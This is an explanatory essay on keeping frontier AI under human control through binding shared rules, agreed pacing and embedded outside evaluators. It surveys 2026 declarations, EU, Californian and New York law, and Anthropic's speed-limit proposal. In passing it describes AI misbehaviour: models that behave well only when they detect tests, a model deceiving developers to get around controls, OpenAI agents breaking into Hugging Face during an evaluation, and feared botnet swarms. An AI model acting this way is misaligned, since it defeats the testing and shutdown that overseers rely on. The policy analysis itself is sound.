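# Keeping advanced AI under human control through shared rules and cooperation

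## What the claim says and what it depends on

Many governments, scientists and AI companies hold that strict rules, shared by everyone who builds the most powerful AI, can keep it under human control. The claim's current official wording, "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", comes from *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September under the names of 22 political leaders. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, endorsed the same principle before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) explains the principle: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by July the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic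 had each argued in writing that the most advanced AI needs regulation soon.

These are all claims about what should happen. Whether rules can make it happen is a separate question that needs a longer argument.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program and do mathematics. Shared rules put the same obligations on every developer or state able to build such models, whether through a law, a treaty or a looser agreement. A rule is binding, rather than voluntary, if breaking it carries a legal penalty. The claim is strongest when the rules are both shared and binding, unlike a promise made by several companies, which isn't binding, or one country's law for its own firms, which isn't shared.

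### Three senses of control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that even works that discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. They define it broadly as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They use this definition to distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of things people care about, such as a reliable food supply, which AI could disrupt without any system escaping its operators.

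In arguments over AI rules, "control" has three senses. The first is steering a task by making the decisions within it. The second is being able to see that a system has gone wrong and change its behaviour or switch it off, whoever makes the moment-to-moment decisions. The third is governing society, where human institutions decide on laws, the use of force and who gets what. A passenger in a self-driving taxi does not steer it, but the company that runs the taxi can halt the fleet, and a legislature can ban such taxis from the roads.

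Rules on developers mostly aim to ensure that people can stop or correct an AI system. Human control in this sense means that people can direct the system, notice when it goes wrong, correct it and shut it down. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists much the same powers, but adds that people must keep the final decision and extends the principle from single interactions to the regulation of whole societies. The term "human control" then covers all three senses.

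A dispute in November 2026 showed how much confusion this can cause. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI much more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. She also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview about "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Mills also included his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic trains its Claude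 models not to undermine human oversight. Meanwhile, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to keep meaningful supervision over AI that helps build the next generation of AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quoted his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different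 in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Distinguishing the three senses of control resolves much of the apparent conflict. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases concerns steering, so it is consistent with his opposition to government by AI. His remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with his denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered it only as one possible future. His demand for supervision of AI that builds AI concerns the ability to stop and correct it. Wang and Altman were speaking about who governs society, and Amodei's stated position on that question is close to theirs. All three run companies, or parts of companies, whose products do more and more of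 the steering.

The senses of control affect one another, because people who give up enough of the steering may also lose the ability to correct the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names three things people need in order to intervene: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. A manager may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and a hospital may have the right to shut down a system but no acceptable way to treat its patients without it. People can still remain in control without approving each action, because they can rely largely on limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, The Straits Times reported. This shows that staff have given up most of the steering in that task, but not whether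 they could still catch and reverse a serious fault.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Official definitions differ on when control counts as lost, as a comparison in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) shows. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for systems that already operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A rule meant to prevent the harm has to use something like the European test, which applies as soon as a developer's off switch becomes unreliable, even if nothing has happened yet. The experts also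 judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, but their evidence ends before December 2025. It therefore doesn't cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In US government texts since 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" can mean AI of any kind, which can mislead readers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, issued that day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

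### How developers make a frontier model

A rule has to attach to something, and each stage in the making of a model gives regulators a different place to attach one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to give a leading model its initial training. Building such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Inspectors can count large stocks of chips because they are physical objects. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

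During the first stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, and performance improves. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text at the end of this stage; a lower loss means a stronger base model. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly. Engineers therefore cannot confirm that a model is controllable by reading through it, and have to rely heavily on tests.

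The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass an automatic check. This strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may differ from what the developer intended.

The developer then connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The result is an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human oversight. A company can use agents internally without releasing them, so a rule on public release would miss this use, and outsiders know especially little about it. A company can also publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall them afterward, so a rule that takes effect only after publication comes too late.

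Regulators can impose a duty at any of these stages. They often do this by setting a threshold, a measured level of compute or capability, for example, above which stricter rules apply. The duty might be to produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The five links

The argument from shared rules to human control has five links:

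1. Sufficiency: some rule exists that would secure human control if every developer obeyed it.
2. Measurability: the rule applies to something that people can measure.
3. Willingness: the parties have reason to accept the rule and to keep it.
4. Detection: someone can find out when a party breaks it.
5. Enforcement: a penalty or a forced halt follows in time to prevent the harm.

Suppose a rule barred developers from training any model above a certain amount of compute until outside assessors had accepted its safety case. The rule would be insufficient if assessors could accept the case for a model that later resists correction. They might well do so, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab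 Employee Open Letter* (2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, asked what good any security measures would be against self-improving superintelligent machines. If his doubt is justified, the rule would not help even if every developer followed it.

Measurability fails if a developer can reach a dangerous capability while staying under the compute limit. This is a real risk because developers have recently drawn more of their gains from later training and from extra computation when the model is used.

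Competition makes AI companies less willing to slow down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their situation to a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down loses its place if its rival races ahead, and a company can gain by racing if its rival slows down. A shared rule changes these incentives only if each side expects the other to keep it, which depends heavily on being able to detect violations.

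Detecting violations requires verification, which means checking that parties do what they agreed to do rather than taking their word for it. For the invented rule, somebody would have to know where the large stocks of chips are and what their owners run on them. Enforcement then has to act faster than the technology spreads and improves. A fine two years after the breach may deter a company from selling a faulty product, but it does nothing about model weights that anyone can already download. There would be even less time to act under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human direction.

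The argument needs all five links, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. If, for illustration, each link has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But another safeguard may compensate for a failed link. If a backup has a 50% chance of making up for each failure, the chance for each link rises to 90%, and the chance for all five rises to about 59%. Engineers layer several imperfect protections for this reason, a practice they call defence in depth.

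The links are not independent. Good detection helps by making states more willing to sign. But a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat both the original rule and its backup at once, in which case the backup is worth much less than the calculation assumes. Likewise, a second test adds little if a model can recognise both as tests.

The claim that rules will keep AI under control does not hold if a step it depends on fails and has no backup. The rules might still reduce the danger, just as a speed limit slows traffic even when many drivers ignore it. It is unclear how well this comparison applies to AI, because if one uncontrolled system could do catastrophic damage, a single developer outside the rules might be enough to cause it.

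### Where the positions part

Supporters of binding rules on all frontier developers believe that compulsory testing and outside evaluation would be enough to keep advanced AI under human control if everyone complied. They look to legal penalties to make developers willing to comply, since promises alone do not.

Supporters of an agreed slower pace doubt that safety rules are enough at the current speed of development. They want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed strengthening detection with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company.

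Supporters of a treaty ban on superintelligence doubt that any rule about how to build it could be enough. Their approach depends on states being willing to forbid it and able to catch and stop violators. An open letter reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter would keep a prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports developing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first.

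Those who doubt shared rules altogether expect rivals to be unwilling to cooperate and unable to detect each other's violations, so the rules would restrain only the parties honest enough to obey them. Some governments also prefer other approaches. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the American vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

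## The case for binding rules on all frontier developers

The case for binding rules starts from the fact that what benefits an AI company does not always benefit everyone else. If it did, working with these companies instead of regulating them would be enough.

Most of the harm from a failed frontier model can fall on people outside the company that built it. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers. Outsiders bear more of the harm in a larger disaster, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a safety test costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The test prevents $1 billion in expected harm. But if the developer would be bankrupt after paying out $5 billion, the test saves it only $50 million in expected damages, so a developer that considers only its own costs will skip the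 test.

Courts can't fully correct this incentive. They award damages after the harm, when a bankrupt developer has little left to pay, and victims may struggle to prove which model helped cause a cyberattack or an epidemic. Executives would suffer in a worldwide catastrophe like anyone else, but they would also collect much of the profit if nothing went wrong. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles for keeping people in charge of AI, calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. That would give executives more to lose, but prosecution would still come too late for the victims, which is the argument for rules that apply before any harm occurs.

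Competition penalises any developer that takes more care than the law demands. This limits how much good intentions can help, because a company that keeps taking extra care shrinks, and less careful rivals take its place.

A rule that binds every developer removes most of the penalty for slowing down. If each has to test for three months, they all lose three months of sales, but none falls behind the others. It is therefore consistent for a chief executive to refuse to slow down alone and to ask for a law that slows everyone.

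A binding duty works only if it covers every serious competitor. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international limits on AI, wants a treaty to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies move to wherever the rules are loosest. A large market can partly prevent this on its own. The law firm Cooley explains that the European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. But a developer can avoid it by giving up its European customers, and the Act doesn't reach a laboratory outside the EU that works only for its own government.

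Small companies can reasonably object to rules that bind every developer, because lawyers and evaluators are harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. Legislators can exempt them by setting a size threshold, which works as long as only large companies can build dangerous models.

Defenders of binding rules also point out that other hazardous industries already have to follow such rules. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate for each new design. The US nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants. In each case, the company has to show that its product is safe enough before exposing the public to it.

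The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a drug trial can count illnesses and deaths among patients who did and didn't take the drug, but no agreed test shows whether a future model would resist being shut down. The Pro-Human signatories use the comparison more narrowly, to call for testing whether chatbots worsen suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems. Still, a drug company can't sell a product that it cannot show is safe. By the same reasoning, the lack of a good test for control is a reason to make the developer wait. This is the strongest conclusion the argument supports, and most official proposals would require much less of developers.

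### What governments and campaigners propose

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which leaders signed in September 2026, asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. In the text published by the Finnish president's office, the leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing but do not promise to pass laws requiring it.

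On 21 September the signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and listed the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. The absence of the US and China matters most because their companies build most frontier models.

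Britain has since put forward its own plan. Burnham wants to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
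4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those details matter because the guardrails don't yet specify when a developer must hold a model back.

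The Red Lines campaign, launched at the UN in September 2025, wants prohibitions. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several leading Chinese academics. The organisers don't endorse a particular list of limits, but they give examples. One would ban AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another would ban developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of them.

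The campaign's enforcement plan closely resembles the regime for nuclear power. States would sign a treaty and write it into national law. National regulators would license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency checked compliance. The organisers report that participants in six workshops across five countries kept naming the same six areas of unacceptable risk, including loss of control. People who attend such workshops probably already favour red lines, so this is weak evidence of what governments would accept. The deadline also looks unachievable, because Britain is aiming for a looser agreement in 2027.

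*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains the most concrete clauses on control:

- Operators must be able to shut down a powerful AI system promptly.
- Developers must not design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.
- A highly autonomous system needs independent review before its development begins, unless people can obviously control it.

A coalition drafted the text in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that promotes it. More than 900 people have signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. In an accompanying online poll of 1,004 likely American voters, 80% preferred "humans in charge", with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated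 AI. The result suggests that the principle is popular across party lines, but it is weaker evidence that voters would support a particular rule once they knew its drawbacks.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the only one of the year's main international texts signed by both governments and developers. It lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as France, Japan and the UK, which had not joined the September call at its launch. The developers committed to building fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They made a much looser commitment to outside evaluation, promising to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

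### What the law requires

Three laws put binding duties on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act covers a wide range of products but has a chapter on general-purpose models. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) cover only frontier models.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
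|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, under compute and revenue thresholds like California's |
| What they must do | Test models, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect models from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours |
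| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

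"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU, for example to public health or security. The European compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model can be covered by the European law but not the American ones.

The penalties also differ greatly. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The European maximum for that company would be at least fifteen times as much, and it rises with company size, while the American maximums are fixed. A developer earning tens of billions of dollars could treat a single Californian fine as a minor expense, though it might still fear the lawsuit and the publicity.

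Legislators changed two of these laws in 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect in late July, postponed the Act's rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review noted. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. In New York, amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's law and removed the strictest clause of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

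The federal government could also block the state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a federal statute can override one, and companies that face different rules in each state have a reason to lobby for such a statute.

The AI Office has the strongest powers of any of these regulators. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model taken off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models before release. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, which is few people to examine every leading developer's models.

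### Which demands the law already meets

Existing law meets the demands for disclosure more fully than the other demands. California requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. All three laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

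The reporting rules have gaps, however. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit and requires signs of a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape like the one in July, which injured no one and began during a test, might therefore not count. Regulators trying to preserve control need to hear about such escapes because they are the best warning of more serious ones.

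These laws also do not guarantee that one government will learn what another knows. After the July break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The leaders' demand for shared incident reports is meant to address this gap.

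Current law only partly meets the demand for testing. European law requires developers to test their most capable models and lets the AI Office run its own evaluations. In California, a developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to hire any. It could comply with the law by publishing a framework with weak tests and following it.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Under the AI Act, a company has to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, but it does not have to wait for approval. Medicines law differs mainly in requiring the regulator's approval before sale. Under the AI Act, the regulator has to find a problem and act on it, which may be too late if the model's weights are already public.

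The EU comes closest to requiring developers to stop. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign commit to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They make that judgment themselves, though the AI Office can step in if it disagrees. American states have considered stricter rules but not enacted them. Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

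Some official advisers think the EU itself should demand more. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Commission's science and ethics advisers, recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse, while letting lower-risk applications move faster. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, which a unit of 36 people would have difficulty doing.

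### Do declarations matter?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still dismiss most of the proposals, because declarations aren't binding. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the two groups that run the Red Lines campaign, complained that the Paris text was too weak. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the text contained no shared risk limits and that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed it. The text is also very cautious about cooperation, with signatories seeing value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, reacted similarly to the September speeches at the UN, welcoming the calls for coordination but saying that the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

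The usual reply is that norms and standards often come before law and make it easier to write. A voluntary standard can gain legal force if a court treats it as accepted practice when deciding whether a company was negligent, or if a legislature copies it into a statute. The Paris signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so their promise would require much more of them than it did at signing if a government recognised a demanding standard.

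One voluntary commitment on AI safety has already become a legal requirement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers pledged to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers from January 2026. California might have acted without the pledge, but it is easier to require a document that most of the companies concerned have already written. One example doesn't show how often voluntary commitments become law, and people tend to forget those that had no effect.

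The example also shows that promises to publish safety thresholds are easier to turn into law than promises to stop. In Seoul the companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. California required the companies to publish those thresholds but left the decision to stop with them.

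## The case for an agreed slower pace

Current laws require developers to test and report, but allow them to improve their models as fast as they can. Supporters of a slower pace think otherwise good safety rules can fail if development moves too fast. Suppose evaluators need three months to examine a model properly, and a developer trains a more capable one every two months. By the time the evaluators finish, the developer's staff are already using a model that no outsider has examined.

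Measurements of AI progress give this worry some support. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks become eight times as long during a year-long safety project. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean greater danger. Anthropic has also conceded that the growth could level off, but nobody can count on that.

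Pacing would slow this growth without stopping it. As Amodei described it in September, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Supporters want companies to slow down together, in a way that others can check, because competition penalises any company that takes extra care alone. The best-known people making this argument run or work for the companies that would have to slow down.

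### How the proposal developed

Anthropic said in a 4 June 2026 essay, *When AI Builds Itself*, that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes the company's main fear, that rare faults in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control.

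Anthropic thinks a credible pause needs several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. These conditions were so far from being met that Anthropic gave up nothing by offering to pause if they were. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, without setting conditions. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no laboratory paused.

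The next document, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a statement by employees that calls on the government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self improvement*). The signatories asked for the means to slow down, and someone could sign without wanting to use them yet.

On 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62 and other companies 18. The total later passed 1,300. The list doesn't show what most staff at these companies think, because almost half the July signatories came from Anthropic and Google's 191 are a tiny share of its workforce. Senior leaders also signed, including Amodei, the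 chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The statement did not specify how fast is too fast. One reading, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to merely not attaching a rocket engine to it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

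In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the Hugging Face break-in. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a worry and gave no calculation for it.

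Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. By November, Amodei had turned much of the second step into an outline for a US law.

### What Amodei wants the law to require

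The outline's five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises them and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the length of the proposed wait.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
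|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or a licensed third party, with power to block a release or internal training | Works with outside evaluators that it chooses itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside assessors | Has had a METR team inside the company since October |
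| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block models whose safety and security have not improved to match | Has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |

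The middle column lists proposed duties for every frontier company, and the right-hand column lists what Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the new steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them. Anthropic could make them harder to drop by writing them into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, because breaking them could then lead to a fine.

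Unlike existing laws, the proposed law would apply from the start of training, so it would cover work that outsiders never see, and it would let an auditor stop that work. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that Amodei wants auditors to stage cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its weights from theft.

The speed limit is meant to interrupt a feedback loop in which each new model helps researchers design the next one faster. A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of development, however capable the models become. In Anthropic's version, staff can still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait, which gives that research a head start.

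The fifth principle sets no fixed delay. Once a model reached a capability threshold, its developer could go no further until the developer had improved safety and security to match, so a company that solved its safety problems quickly would lose little time. This would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety, if regulators could tell real improvements from superficial ones.

Amodei says the federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with the law.

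### Embedded evaluators at work

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly in its finished form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Tests of finished models also can't show whether a company's monitors cover everything its staff do with a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator and wants embedded access for itself, but the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, which supports the argument.

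Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That would have been hard to measure without access to the company's research, and it is directly relevant to whether a speed limit is needed.

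Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, which a bank cannot do to its regulator.

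A law could take away the company's power to expel evaluators, as Amodei proposes, but it could not quickly create a large profession of qualified people with no ties to the industry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity.

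OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, whereas Anthropic promised permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

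Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers won't assume that Apollo found no problems, but they still won't see the evidence.

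### How other companies responded

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the September essay within hours, Parekh reports. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, disagreed. Google, xAI and OpenAI then signed the White House accord of 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord's measures as voluntary internal controls, voluntary independent audits and voluntary oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Signing the accord therefore did not commit Google or xAI to the slower pace their leaders had just endorsed.

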